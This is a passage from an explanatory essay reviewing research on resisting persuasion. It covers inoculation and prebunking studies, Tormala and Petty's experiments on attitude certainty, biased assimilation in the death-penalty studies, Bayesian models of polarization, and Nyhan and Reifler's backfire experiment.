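John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. As Fransen and colleagues report it, people who had read refutations resisted a later attack modestly better than people who had read nothing, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who had read arguments supporting their belief was about half as large, and only about half of the studies made that comparison. The meta-analysis left out all of McGuire's own experiments because he had published too few statistics.

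In the replication, belief fell by 1.40 points after the attack among people who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read support and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The refutation group's belief fell 0.8 points less than that of the group that read nothing. Because it had started slightly lower, it ended 0.6 points higher. The effect is real, but much smaller than the 3.7 points in the first experiment. For antibiotics alone, the refutations did not protect belief significantly better than reading nothing.

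### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Researchers now use inoculation mostly against misinformation, and often call it "prebunking". Many of these treatments don't refute any particular claim. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players pretend to spread fake news and so learn the tricks that make it persuasive. Fransen and colleagues point out that this differs from McGuire's process because it teaches people to recognise manipulation and doesn't give them reasons for a belief they hold.

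Critics doubt that the game teaches even that. Suppose people judge 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. Before the game they call 60 of the false headlines and 20 of the true ones false. Afterwards they call 75 of the false headlines false, but also 35 of the true ones. They are right about 140 of the 200 headlines both times. In a study that used only false headlines, the rise from 60 to 75 would look like a success, even though people had only become readier to say "false". If they had still rejected only 20 true headlines, they would have been right about 155, a real improvement in judgement.

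In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of such games using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to give one answer. They concluded that the games had not made players better at telling true news from fake, only more inclined to call any news false. In 2025 Almog Simchon and colleagues applied the same method to 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants. They found that people became better at telling reliable from unreliable news, with no general shift towards answering "false". Simchon's co-author Sander van der Linden helped to create *Bad News*, but the later analysis covers far more data and should count for more, at least on how people rate headlines in an experiment.

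McGuire's experiments can't settle the matter, because he attacked only beliefs he treated as true. Protecting a belief against argument is useful only if the belief is true. Doctors no longer recommend a yearly chest X-ray for everyone, so the students whose belief in it McGuire protected most successfully became harder to persuade of something that turned out to be right.

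## Resisting strong and weak arguments for compulsory exams

McGuire measured only agreement, so he would have missed anyone who kept the same opinion but held it more firmly. The psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty looked for such people in experiments published in 2002 and described again in a chapter of Knowles and Linn's *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004). They give the example of Eddie, who opposes abortion rights and hears a political candidate defend them. Eddie thinks of objections and doesn't change his mind. Tormala and Petty wanted to know whether he would be more convinced than before, and whether that would depend on how good the candidate's case was.

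### One message with two descriptions

Tormala and Petty told undergraduates that their university might introduce comprehensive exams that students would have to pass in their final year to graduate. They said they were collecting reactions for the university and asked the students to list objections. The students then read several arguments that the exams would improve grades, make the university part of a national trend, lead to higher starting salaries for graduates, and let students compare their scores with those at other universities.

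Tormala and Petty gave students the same message but described it in two ways. They told some students that it contained the university's strongest arguments. They told others that it contained weak arguments, because the researchers wanted reactions to every kind of point. A control group heard about the exams, read an article on another topic and listed no objections. The table shows the average ratings from two of the experiments.

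| | No message | Message described as weak | Message described as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the exams, basic experiment | 4.82 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| Certainty, basic experiment | 5.10 | 4.33 | 6.16 |
| Attitude to the exams, voting experiment | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| Certainty, voting experiment | 4.83 | 4.78 | 5.39 |

The message didn't reliably change attitudes under either description. Students who thought they had read the university's strongest arguments were surer of their attitudes than the control group, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the basic experiment and 0.4 in the voting experiment. Students who thought the arguments were weak were no surer than the control group, even though they had read the same text and their objections were as numerous and as good as the first group's.

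In another experiment, Tormala and Petty varied the strength of the arguments themselves. The pattern was the same, according to *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer, 2023). Students who had countered strong arguments were more certain of their attitudes than those who had countered weak ones, although the two groups had similar attitudes.

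The claim that a weak attack leaves certainty unchanged is less secure than the claim that a strong one raises it. In the basic experiment, students who thought the arguments were weak scored 0.77 below the control group. The difference wasn't statistically reliable and didn't appear in the voting experiment, but it would be sizeable if it were real. In another chapter of the same book, Kathleen Fuegen and Jack Brehm similarly predict, on the basis of their theory, that a few weak arguments that threaten no cherished value will soften strong feelings more than many strong arguments will.

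### Voting, and a second message

Certainty matters partly because people are more likely to act on opinions they are sure of. In the voting experiment, Tormala and Petty asked the students how they would vote if the university put the exams to a ballot. Attitude and intended vote correlated at 0.68 in the control group, 0.72 among students who thought the message was weak, and 0.89 among those who thought it was strong. Squaring these correlations shows that attitudes accounted for about half of the variation in intended votes in the first two groups and about four-fifths in the third. There was no actual ballot, so the experiment measured only intentions.

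In a separate experiment, students argued against the message, spent about 15 minutes on an unrelated task, and then read a second message supporting the exams with new arguments. Students who thought they had resisted a strong case hardly changed their views, while those who thought they had resisted a weak one shifted towards the exams as much as the control group did. McGuire's refutations of weak objections did protect students' beliefs, but these were beliefs they had rarely thought about.

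Certainty doesn't protect every opinion in this way. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports that greater certainty makes one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion but ambivalent attitudes less resistant. A student who opposes the exams but sees real advantages in them might therefore become more certain after arguing against the university's case, and then be easier to persuade.

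### What people infer from holding firm

Tormala and Petty explain their results with attribution theory, which concerns how people explain behaviour. If a man shouts at a driver who has reversed into his car, onlookers learn little about his temper, because most people would shout. They learn more if he shouts at someone who has asked him the time. Tormala and Petty think people reason about their own opinions in the same way. A student notices that she hasn't changed her mind and asks herself why. If the arguments were strong, the most likely reason is that her opinion is right. If they were weak, she might have resisted them even if she was wrong.

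On this account, a student becomes surer only if she believes both that she resisted the message and that its arguments were good. In one experiment, Tormala and Petty led some students to believe that they had not resisted, and those students did not become surer.

The account also raises a problem for the shopper who becomes surer after refuting a salesperson's pitch. The pitch may have been easy to refute because she was right about the product or because the salesperson was bad at selling. She should become surer only if she can rule out the second explanation. Tormala and Petty suspect that people who resist easily first conclude that they were right, and then allow for the weakness of the attack.

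In later experiments, Tormala and Petty found that resisting a message raised certainty mainly among people who had thought about it carefully or who generally enjoy thinking hard. In two other experiments, resisting raised certainty when the message came from an expert but not when it came from someone with little expertise, apparently because resisting an expert is a harder test of one's view.

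The reason people reject a message can also affect how certain they are of their own attitudes afterwards. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in the handbook chapter *Attitudes*, describe an experiment in which students read a message supporting a campus policy. They were told that the writer belonged to either a large majority or a small minority of students who supported it. Students largely rejected the message when it came from the minority, but then became less certain of their own attitudes. Follow-up experiments found that this happened only when students thought they had rejected the message because of who wrote it and considered that an illegitimate reason. In Coppock's Thanksgiving story, a relative who realised that she had turned against the wall only because of her uncle should become less sure of her view.

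### Answering badly and failing to answer

Resisting a message can also reduce certainty. In an experiment described in Knowles and Linn, Tormala and Petty asked students for their views on the exams and how sure they were, then gave them the message and asked for objections. A computer supposedly compared each student's objections with those of other students, then displayed a randomly chosen verdict that the objections were strong or weak. The students' attitudes stayed the same, but those told that their objections were weak became less certain. The others remained as certain as before, at about 7 on a 9-point scale.

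The students also said how many phone calls they would make to tell other students about the benefits of the exams. Attitudes correlated at 0.42 with the number of calls among students who thought their objections were strong. Among those who thought their objections were weak, the correlation was 0.16, which wasn't statistically reliable. In four experiments published in 2006, Tormala, Clarkson and Petty found that people who thought they had resisted badly were also easier to persuade later. A campaigner might therefore benefit from a message even if it changes nobody's mind at first.

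Tormala and Petty offer two explanations for why students who heard that their objections were strong didn't become surer of their view. These students were already near the top of the certainty scale, and nobody had told them that the message itself was strong. Because it mixed good arguments with poor ones, they may not have thought they had resisted a strong message.

Rucker and Petty (2004) studied people who tried to resist a message and failed. The message was so compelling that people who looked for faults in it found few and changed their minds. They were surer of their new opinion than others who had changed by the same amount after thinking about the message more neutrally. Tormala and Rucker explain that people who search for a flaw without finding one conclude that the argument must be right. This is reasonable if they searched competently, because a reader who wasn't looking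 for flaws could easily have missed one.

### Attack messages in the 2012 election

Nearly all of this research took place in a single session and used proposals that students had often only just heard of. Vitriol, Lavine and Borgida, in *Meta-Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, instead followed 295 American students through the last two months of the 2012 presidential campaign. In September they asked the students whom they supported, how confident they were in that choice, and how much they knew and cared about politics. Shortly before the election, each student read a message, based on real campaign material, that attacked either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, and wrote down any thoughts about it. After the election the students said how they had voted.

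Among students who read an attack on their own candidate, those who knew and cared little about politics became less confident in their choice. More engaged students stayed about as confident as before, apparently in part because they wrote more objections. Students who became more confident, or lost less confidence, were more likely to report voting for the candidate they had chosen in September.

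The attacks therefore didn't make engaged voters surer. Vitriol and colleagues had expected this because these voters already held strong opinions. By November, they had probably also heard most of the accusations. The evidence that the attacks affected the two kinds of voter differently is modest, because Vitriol and colleagues used one-tailed tests and the range of plausible values for the difference included zero. They also counted a comment that the message was "unfair" or "biased" as an objection, though such a comment is easier to write than a reply to the message's arguments. They didn't vary the strength of the attacks, so the study can't show whether weak ones have a different effect.

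### Refuting the message or supporting one's own view

Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer asked whether the strength of an opposing argument matters only to people who think they have refuted it. Someone who hears an argument for fracking can look for mistakes in it or think of reasons to oppose fracking, such as the risk to drinking water. Psychologists call the second response bolstering. Blankenship and colleagues expected that people who think they have bolstered their view would pay less attention to how good the opposing argument was.

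In one experiment, 241 students who supported drug testing for welfare recipients read three arguments against it: that most recipients spend the money on necessities, that they are no more likely than others to have a drug problem, and that such laws discriminate against the poor. All the students read the same text, but half expected the strongest reasons against testing and half expected the weakest. They then wrote down their thoughts, which a computer supposedly analysed. Everyone received a score of 9 out of 10, but some were told that they had refuted the message very well and others that they had given their own opinion a great deal of support.

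The other experiment involved 287 students and a proposal for "university service", under which students would work for the university while they studied or pay the higher fees charged to students from other states. Most students at the university opposed the proposal. The participants read four arguments for it, and the table shows how certain they were afterwards on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Topic and feedback | Message described as weakest | Message described as strongest |
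|---|---|---|
| Drug testing, "you refuted the message" | 6.12 | 7.00 |
| Drug testing, "you supported your own view" | 6.66 | 6.53 |
| University service, "you refuted the message" | 6.14 | 6.93 |
| University service, "you supported your own view" | 6.62 | 6.58 |

(The article prints 6.38 in place of 6.14, but that is the average for everyone who expected weak reasons, and the other figures imply 6.14.)

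Students who believed they had refuted the drug-testing message were 0.53 standard deviations surer of their view if they thought the message was strong. The gap was about as large for the university service message. Among students who believed they had bolstered their own view, describing the message as strong or weak made no difference to how sure they were.

Neither experiment included a group that read no message, so we can't tell whether refuting strong reasons raised certainty, refuting weak reasons lowered it, or both. Blankenship and colleagues describe a decrease after the weak message, while Tormala and Petty's theory predicts an increase after the strong one. Certainty among the students who believed they had bolstered their view was in between, at about 6.6. But they had received a score of 9 out of 10, which may have raised their certainty, so they aren't a neutral baseline.

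In the university service experiment, students who believed they had refuted the strongest reasons were also more willing to sign a petition or defend their view in public (6.61, against 5.78 for those who believed they had refuted the weakest). They thought they knew more about the programme and their own attitude to it (5.6 against 4.6), although both groups had learned about the programme from the same text a few minutes earlier.

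Blankenship and colleagues then analysed the two parts of certainty, clarity and correctness, separately. The strong description affected clarity but had no detectable effect on correctness, a result they call tentative. If it holds up, it is a problem for Tormala and Petty's explanation, in which people conclude that their attitude must be correct. The students may have become more certain only that they opposed the proposal, without becoming more certain that they were right to oppose it.

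There seems to be no large preregistered replication of the 2002 experiments, with methods and predictions published in advance. The experiments by Blankenship and colleagues come closest, because other researchers found a similar pattern on two new topics. Each group had 58 to 73 students. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers need about 64 people per group, and for the same chance of detecting the smaller rise in Tormala and Petty's voting experiment, they would need about 110. The difference between refuting and bolstering had p-values of 0.02 and 0.03 in the two experiments, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

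### When answering an argument should make people surer

Suppose a student is 70% sure that compulsory exams are a bad idea. If she is right, she will find a good answer to the university's strongest arguments 80% of the time. If she is wrong, she will find one 40% of the time. Finding a good answer is twice as likely if she is right, so it should raise her confidence to about 82%. The university's weakest arguments are much easier to answer. She will find a good answer 98% of the time if she is right and 95% if she is wrong, so finding one should raise her confidence only to about 71%.

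Tormala and Petty's students changed in much the same way, although they rated their certainty rather than the probability that they were right. The rise to 82% is justified only if the student could also have failed to find a good answer to the strongest arguments. If she does fail, her confidence should drop to 44%, and she should now think the exams are slightly more likely to be a good idea than a bad one. The people whom Rucker and Petty persuaded changed sides in this way.

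Students who thought they were reading weak arguments also knew why: the researchers had apparently chosen the arguments because they were weak. The arguments were therefore as uninformative as an opponent picked for arguing badly, and the students had no reason to guess that the university had nothing better. But Richard was trying to be convincing about octopuses, so the listener could learn from his failure, and the finding that weak attacks don't raise certainty does not apply to him.

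Richard's bad argument has more in common with the message described as strong. Students who thought they were reading the university's best case may have found it disappointing and concluded that there was no good case for the exams. They might then have become surer because the best arguments seemed poor, not because they had resisted good ones. The ratings in the experiments by Blankenship and colleagues are consistent with this, since students who expected the strongest reasons rated them only about 5 out of 9 for persuasiveness.

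The bolstering results count against this explanation. If students were reacting to how weak the best available case was, the description should have mattered whether they believed they had refuted the message or supported their own view. The description mattered only when they believed they had refuted the message, as Tormala and Petty's explanation predicts. But students thinking about their own reasons may have paid less attention to how good the other side's arguments were.

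Whichever explanation is right, the students had no real grounds for their extra certainty. In the exam experiments, both groups read the same message under different descriptions, so at least one description was false. In the experiments by Blankenship and colleagues, the computer's verdict was also invented, since everyone received a score of 9 however good or bad their replies were. A student who trusted both the description and the verdict might reasonably have become surer, but the score was not evidence of how good the replies were.

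People also become more certain after other kinds of false feedback. In research that Tormala and Rucker describe, students listed their thoughts about an issue and then heard that they had listed more or fewer than most people. Those who heard they had listed more believed they had thought harder and became more certain of their attitudes.

Outside the laboratory, people receive no scores and usually decide for themselves whether they have answered an argument. If a student would feel satisfied with her reply 95% of the time whether or not she was right, she can't tell from her satisfaction whether she is right, even when she is answering the strongest argument. She would learn more by showing the reply to someone who supports the exams and asking what is wrong with it.

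## Two studies of the death penalty and how people judge the other side's evidence

Unlike Tormala and Petty's students, most people have to judge for themselves how strong an argument is, and they tend to be harsher on arguments against their own side. Someone may therefore dismiss a decent counterargument as weak because she disagrees with it, and then become surer of her view because the argument seemed weak.

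*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Its participants were 48 undergraduates, some of whom supported capital punishment while the rest opposed it. They read two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one suggesting that it does and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms. Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing. Supporters then said they believed more strongly in deterrence than before, and opponents said they believed in it less. The same evidence had apparently driven the two groups further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarization.

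Most of this happened without any evidence backfiring. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) go through the changes the students reported after each study. After the first study, both groups said they had moved in the direction it supported, but they moved further if it agreed with them. A supporter who goes up 2 points after a favourable study and down 1 after an unfavourable one ends up a point higher, even though each study moved them in the direction it supported. Only the supporters who read the unfavourable study second reported moving in the opposite direction to the evidence, and their shift was small. Lord and colleagues didn't report how much the students' answers varied, so that shift may have been due to chance.

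### Reported change and measured change

The evidence for polarization was the students' own estimates of how far they had moved, on a scale from −8 to +8. Such estimates are hard to make, because people have to remember what they thought earlier and compare it with what they think now. Suppose a student would have put her support for the death penalty at 6 out of 7 both before and after the experiment. After finding flaws in a study that contradicted her view, she feels better able to defend it and says she has moved 2 points towards it. She may have become more certain of the same opinion, or she may only feel that the session went well for her side.

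In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people who judged essays with more bias also reported more change in their attitudes. But people who have just called the other side's essay worthless would probably say they are more convinced, whether or not their opinions have changed.

In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao separated two changes that both look like polarization. A person may go from a moderate position to an extreme one, or may start with no real opinion and settle on a moderate one. They counted only the move to an extreme as genuine polarization, and found that it happened infrequently after people read mixed evidence.

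The 1979 experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show what the students would have said without the studies.

### Three experiments that assigned the evidence at random

For each of three topics, Guess and Coppock surveyed people's views, then showed randomly chosen groups different information in a second survey before asking again.

In the death penalty experiment, 683 people recruited online, all with clear views on the subject, read two invented research reports adapted from the 1979 materials. Each report was favourable to deterrence, unfavourable or inconclusive. The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, surveyed in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw graphs from an invented article suggesting that gun laws reduce deaths and assaults, some saw graphs suggesting the opposite, and some saw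 none. In the minimum wage experiment, 1,170 people watched two videos that argued for a higher wage, argued against it, or were about something mundane.

The table shows how much the evidence changed people's average answers. The death penalty figures are the effect of each additional report, measured on a 7-point scale. The minimum wage figures compare watching two videos on the same side with watching one on each side.

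| Question | Evidence for, shown to opponents | Evidence for, shown to supporters | Evidence against, shown to opponents | Evidence against, shown to supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share wanting stricter gun laws | +2 points | +1 point | −3 points | −7 points |
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 | +$1.40 | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Support for the death penalty | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime | +0.31 | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.36 |

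Every change in the table is in the direction the evidence supported. Counting two further questions, Guess and Coppock had 24 estimates, of which 23 were in that direction and 11 were statistically reliable. The exception was a rise of 0.04 on an index of gun policies, which was smaller than its standard error. Some of the largest changes were among supporters who read evidence against their view, although theories of backlash predict that such people will hold their view more strongly.

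Participants answered the question about crime on a scale from very certain that the death penalty doesn't reduce it to very certain that it does. An opponent who became surer of their view after reading a favourable report would have moved down the scale, but opponents on average moved up. The group that read one report on each side is the closest match to the 1979 experiment. Both supporters and opponents in that group scored about 0.3 points higher on belief in deterrence than people who read two inconclusive reports, though the difference was reliable only among opponents.

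One result does suggest polarization. People who watched one video on each side of the minimum wage debate, both with older presenters, disagreed more about what the minimum wage should be than people who watched the mundane videos (a standard deviation of $4.28 rather than $2.77). Guess and Coppock point out that this could happen if everyone moved in the right direction but some moved much further.

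Guess and Coppock also looked for a minority who backlashed, using a statistical method that estimates an effect for each person from characteristics such as party and ideology. Some of the estimated effects were in the wrong direction, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that people may react differently to a dry summary of research than to a heated argument.

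These reports and graphs looked like respectable research, so the experiments don't test what happens when an argument is plainly bad. But if Lord and colleagues are right about how people rate studies that contradict their views, many participants probably thought poorly of the opposing evidence, and on average participants still moved towards it.

The psychologist Stephanie Anglin has found that people change their beliefs when the evidence is strong and consistent. *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (Hobart and William Smith Colleges, 2025) explains that most earlier experiments on stubbornness gave people studies on both sides of a question. Anglin doubts that anyone should change their mind after seeing such mixed evidence. If one study's result is three times as likely when the death penalty deters crime, and the other's is three times as likely when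 it doesn't, the likelihood ratios are 3 and 1/3, and they cancel out.

In work published in 2019, Anglin instead gave people findings that agreed with each other, and they reported shifting their beliefs. She was so surprised that she checked whether she had miscoded the data. She and three of her students repeated the work on capital punishment, gun control, and video games and aggression, and published it in 2025. The shift often lasted until the next day. A person who doesn't change their mind after reading two conflicting studies may therefore be responding correctly. To show that people ignore evidence, an experimenter has to give them evidence that should change their beliefs.

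### Finding fault with the other side

People may move their beliefs in the right direction, but they judge the other side's arguments more harshly. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith studied how this happens by asking 54 University of Michigan students to rate short arguments on both sides of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should stay because an executed person can never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith stressed to the students that an argument can be strong even if its conclusion is false. The students had given their own opinions four to six weeks earlier.

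On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their view about half as strong as arguments for it, and took reliably longer to read them. When they then had three minutes to write down their thoughts about a conclusion they disagreed with, they wrote at least twice as many objections as supporting points on those issues. Students did not show this bias on executing murderers under 16 or on random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these two issues.

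In a second experiment, 85 Brown University students with similar scores on a test of knowledge about the death penalty read an argument against it. Among those who disagreed with the argument, students with strong feelings rated it lower and wrote more objections than students whose views were just as extreme but less emotional. Some of the extra objections repeated the same point in different words. For example, one student in the first experiment wrote that gay couples could provide as much care as heterosexual ones, then that they could provide as much monitoring and money. Students may have felt they had thoroughly refuted an argument when they had only repeated one objection.

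A more recent study, *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, compares the effects of agreement and argument quality. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked people how strongly they believed eight political claims, then asked them to rate arguments for those claims. The good arguments gave statistics or explained causes, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but agreeing with the claim affected their ratings roughly three times as much, according to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

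That ratio depends on how bad the bad arguments are. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared good arguments with self-contradictory ones in a later experiment with 112 Americans, reported in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*. On a 6-point scale, people rated the good arguments 0.68 points higher. People who thought a claim extremely true rated arguments for it 1.2 points higher than people who thought it extremely false did, so agreement with the claim still mattered more than argument quality, but less than twice as much.

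The self-contradictory arguments also provide the clearest evidence of bias. In an experiment that Hedrih describes, Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote two arguments with nearly the same sentences in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning people each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics. Both versions gave the same evidence, so only the conclusion can explain the difference.

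Experimenters can ask neutral people to rate the arguments, but a listener in an ordinary conversation has only her own rating, which partly reflects her existing opinion.

### Counting the same belief twice

Lord and colleagues didn't fault the students for having less trust in the study that contradicted their views, just as people are right to doubt a report of a herbal cure for cancer. But the researchers objected to the next step, in which students used evidence they had discounted because of their belief to strengthen that same belief.

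Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the death penalty deters murder. She believes that half of all studies on the question are sound and get the right answer, and that the other half are flawed and equally likely to find either answer. She can't tell a sound study from a flawed one. She then reads a study that finds a deterrent effect.

Out of 1,000 such cases, the death penalty deters in 200. In those, she would see favourable results from the 100 sound studies and from 50 of the flawed ones. In the other 800, where it doesn't deter, she would see favourable results only from 200 flawed studies. The death penalty therefore deters in 150 of the 350 cases with a favourable result, so her probability should rise from 20% to 43%.

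Only 100 of the 350 favourable studies are sound, so she should also trust the study less. Seeing the result lowers the chance that it is sound from 50% to 29%. She can be right to doubt the study because of its conclusion, even though it should make her more confident in that conclusion.

She knows only the study's conclusion, so she is wrong to dismiss it as probably flawed and stay at 20%. The 43% already allowed for the chance of a flaw. It would be worse to also count the study as evidence against deterrence. For example, if she thinks that advocates of deterrence are half as likely to rely on a flawed study when they are right as when they are wrong, her probability falls from 20% to 11%. She is then 89% sure that the death penalty doesn't deter, when she should be 57% sure.

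| What the reader does | Chance that the death penalty deters |
|---|---|
| Has not yet read the study | 20% |
| Reads the result and allows for a possible flaw | 43% |
| Examines the methods and finds a real flaw | 20% |
| Finds a real flaw in what she knows is the advocates' best study | 11% |
| Assumes a flaw because of the result, and counts it as the advocates' failure | 11%, but should be 43% |

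The last two rows have the same figure, but only one is justified. In the octopus example, the listener could see that Richard's evidence was irrelevant, whatever his own view of octopuses, so he could fairly count it against the claim. To do the same, the reader here would need a reason to call the study bad that she would also have accepted if the result had gone the other way. The people who rated nearly identical sentences by their conclusions had no such reason.

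### Scrutiny that finds real flaws

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends looking harder for flaws in evidence against one's own view. He imagines Socrates arguing to his friend Cebes, who disagrees, that humans have immortal souls. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In another, the same suspicion makes him examine the argument so carefully that he finds a real ambiguity, which he would have missed if he had agreed with Socrates. Kelly thinks the first Cebes is usually unreasonable and the second is not. The second Cebes rejects the argument because of the ambiguity, which would be just as much of a flaw if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

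The same applies to statistics. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour without it. A believer in deterrence takes this as confirmation and stops there. A sceptic looks for another explanation, and might find that the first state is richer. If that seems a plausible explanation, the difference in murder rates is weaker evidence of deterrence for her than for the believer, who hasn't thought of it. Both may be responding correctly to what they know.

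Edwards and Smith add that looking for mistakes takes effort, so it makes sense to look where a mistake is most likely, in arguments for conclusions that seem improbable. Scientists do this when they check their equipment after a surprising result but not after an expected one. Edwards and Smith limit the defence to people who formed their original belief reasonably, and don't extend it to students who repeated an objection and counted it again.

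Kelly's defence doesn't justify keeping all the confidence people gain in this way. Suppose a reader knows of ten studies for her view and ten against, and five on each side have a serious flaw. She examines the opposing studies closely and finds four of the flawed ones, but she skims the supporting studies and finds only one. She rightly rejects these five, which leaves nine apparently good studies for her view and six against. But if she knows how unevenly she looked, she should expect about four of the nine and one of the six to be flawed, leaving five sound studies on each side.

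Kelly agrees that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs it has favoured. He compares them to someone who has heard about a man called Leopold only from a friend who passes on the bad news and leaves out the good. That person can reasonably think badly of Leopold until they learn what the friend has been doing. Kelly is less sure what to say about people who have never noticed the tendency in themselves.

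### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

If a believer in the death penalty's deterrent effect and a sceptic agree on how often studies are flawed, both should move towards the result of any study they read. Jern and colleagues show that this can fail to hold if another factor also affects the evidence and people disagree about that factor. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what influences what, with probabilities attached.

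In one network, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree with her. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't, and also thinks that most experts probably disagree with him. Both assume that each study has a 90% chance of supporting the experts if the experts are right, and a 50% chance if they are wrong. Getting one study on each side is much more likely if the experts are wrong (50%) than if they are right (18%). Alice and Bob therefore each take the conflict as a sign that the experts are wrong and that they are right. Alice's probability that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

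The calculation is sound, but Alice and Bob can't both be right about what most experts think, and either could look it up. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that the students in 1979 reasoned like this.

To see whether people can reason in a similar way, they ran an experiment about a patient with one of four invented diseases, two in each of two classes. A doctor might be 65% sure that the disease belongs to the first class, mostly because one disease in it is common. One test then points to that common disease, and another points to a rare disease in the second class. The tests can't both be right, and the common disease was more likely to begin with, so the doctor should become surer of the first class. With one set of probabilities they used, the doctor's confidence rises to 82%.

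Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a chart of how common each disease was, followed by two conflicting test results. When the researchers began by asking which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of the people who should have become surer did so. In a comparison group whose tests gave no reason to change, 22% became surer. When the researchers didn't ask the question, 40% of the people who should have become surer became less sure, which was the most common response. People were therefore partly sensitive to what the evidence justified, but many got it wrong.

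Jern and colleagues' network about religion comes closest to modeling a counterargument that strengthens a belief. In a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, people read a story in which church leaders hid new evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Less religious readers became less sure of their religious beliefs, while more religious readers became surer. Jern and colleagues suggest that devout Christians may expect others to challenge their faith if it is true. In their example, a believer's confidence in the faith rises from 82% to 87% after such a challenge.

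With the same numbers, the believer's confidence would have to drop to 76% if nobody challenged the faith. Someone who would also have become more confident without any challenges is reasoning like the witch-hunters Spee described, and no Bayesian network can make that reasoning consistent.

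## The correction about Iraq's weapons and its replications

The devout readers in Batson's experiment grew surer of their faith after reading invented evidence against it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler later reported a similar reaction to genuine evidence. For *When Corrections Fail* (2010), they gave students mock news stories in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some versions also corrected it. On two topics, conservatives who read the correction believed the claim more than conservatives who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

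### Two backfires in five tests

In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a story about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush said there had been a real risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The corrected version added that a newly released Central Intelligence Agency report had concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, and no programme to make them. The students then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion but had hidden or destroyed them.

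Across all the students, the correction made no reliable difference. The claim of backfire rests on an interaction, meaning that the effect of the correction depended on the reader's politics. Nyhan and Reifler placed each student on a scale from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative) and estimated

effect of the correction = 0.24 + 0.36 × ideology.

The correction lowered agreement by about 0.8 points among the most liberal students and raised it by about 1 point among students who scored 2 on the ideology scale. The slope is 0.36 with a standard error of 0.13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the formula fits one straight line to all the students, so the liberals' answers affect its estimates for conservatives.

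Only 33 of the students were conservative. Among them, 32% of those who read no correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read one. With 33 people, these rounded percentages can only come from 6 of 19 and 9 of 14, or from 7 of 22 and 7 of 11. Either way, the gap amounts to about four people's answers.

The following spring, 197 students took part in a second round. It included a new version of the Iraq story and claims on three other subjects.

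| Claim | Group expected to believe it | Effect of the correction in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | Conservatives | Belief rose |
| Iraq had banned weapons (2006) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Belief rose |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No reliable change |
| The United States fought in Afghanistan for a gas pipeline | Liberals | No reliable change |

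On tax cuts, agreement among conservatives was 36% without the correction and 67% with it, among 60 people. On Iraq, the interaction was reliable again but had the opposite sign, so the correction now worked best on conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives had followed the Bush administration in giving other reasons for the war, or that they cared less about Iraq by then. The correction failed among conservative students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them.

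Nyhan and Reifler also mention the wording of the question as a possible reason the 2005 and 2006 results differed, and it deserves more attention. In 2005 the statement included the idea that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons, and the correction told readers that he had decided to destroy known stockpiles in the 1990s. A conservative who hadn't thought about where the weapons went might have found the statement more plausible after reading that. In 2006 both the question and the correction left this out.

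### Accurate corrections are not weak arguments

The message about Iraq was about as good as evidence on the subject could be, since even the Bush administration did not dispute that Iraq had no stockpiles. The experiment is therefore like the case of the believer in apricot seeds who reads a sound correction. It doesn't show how people react to a bad argument, and even a perfect replication would not show whether Richard's listener should become surer about octopuses.

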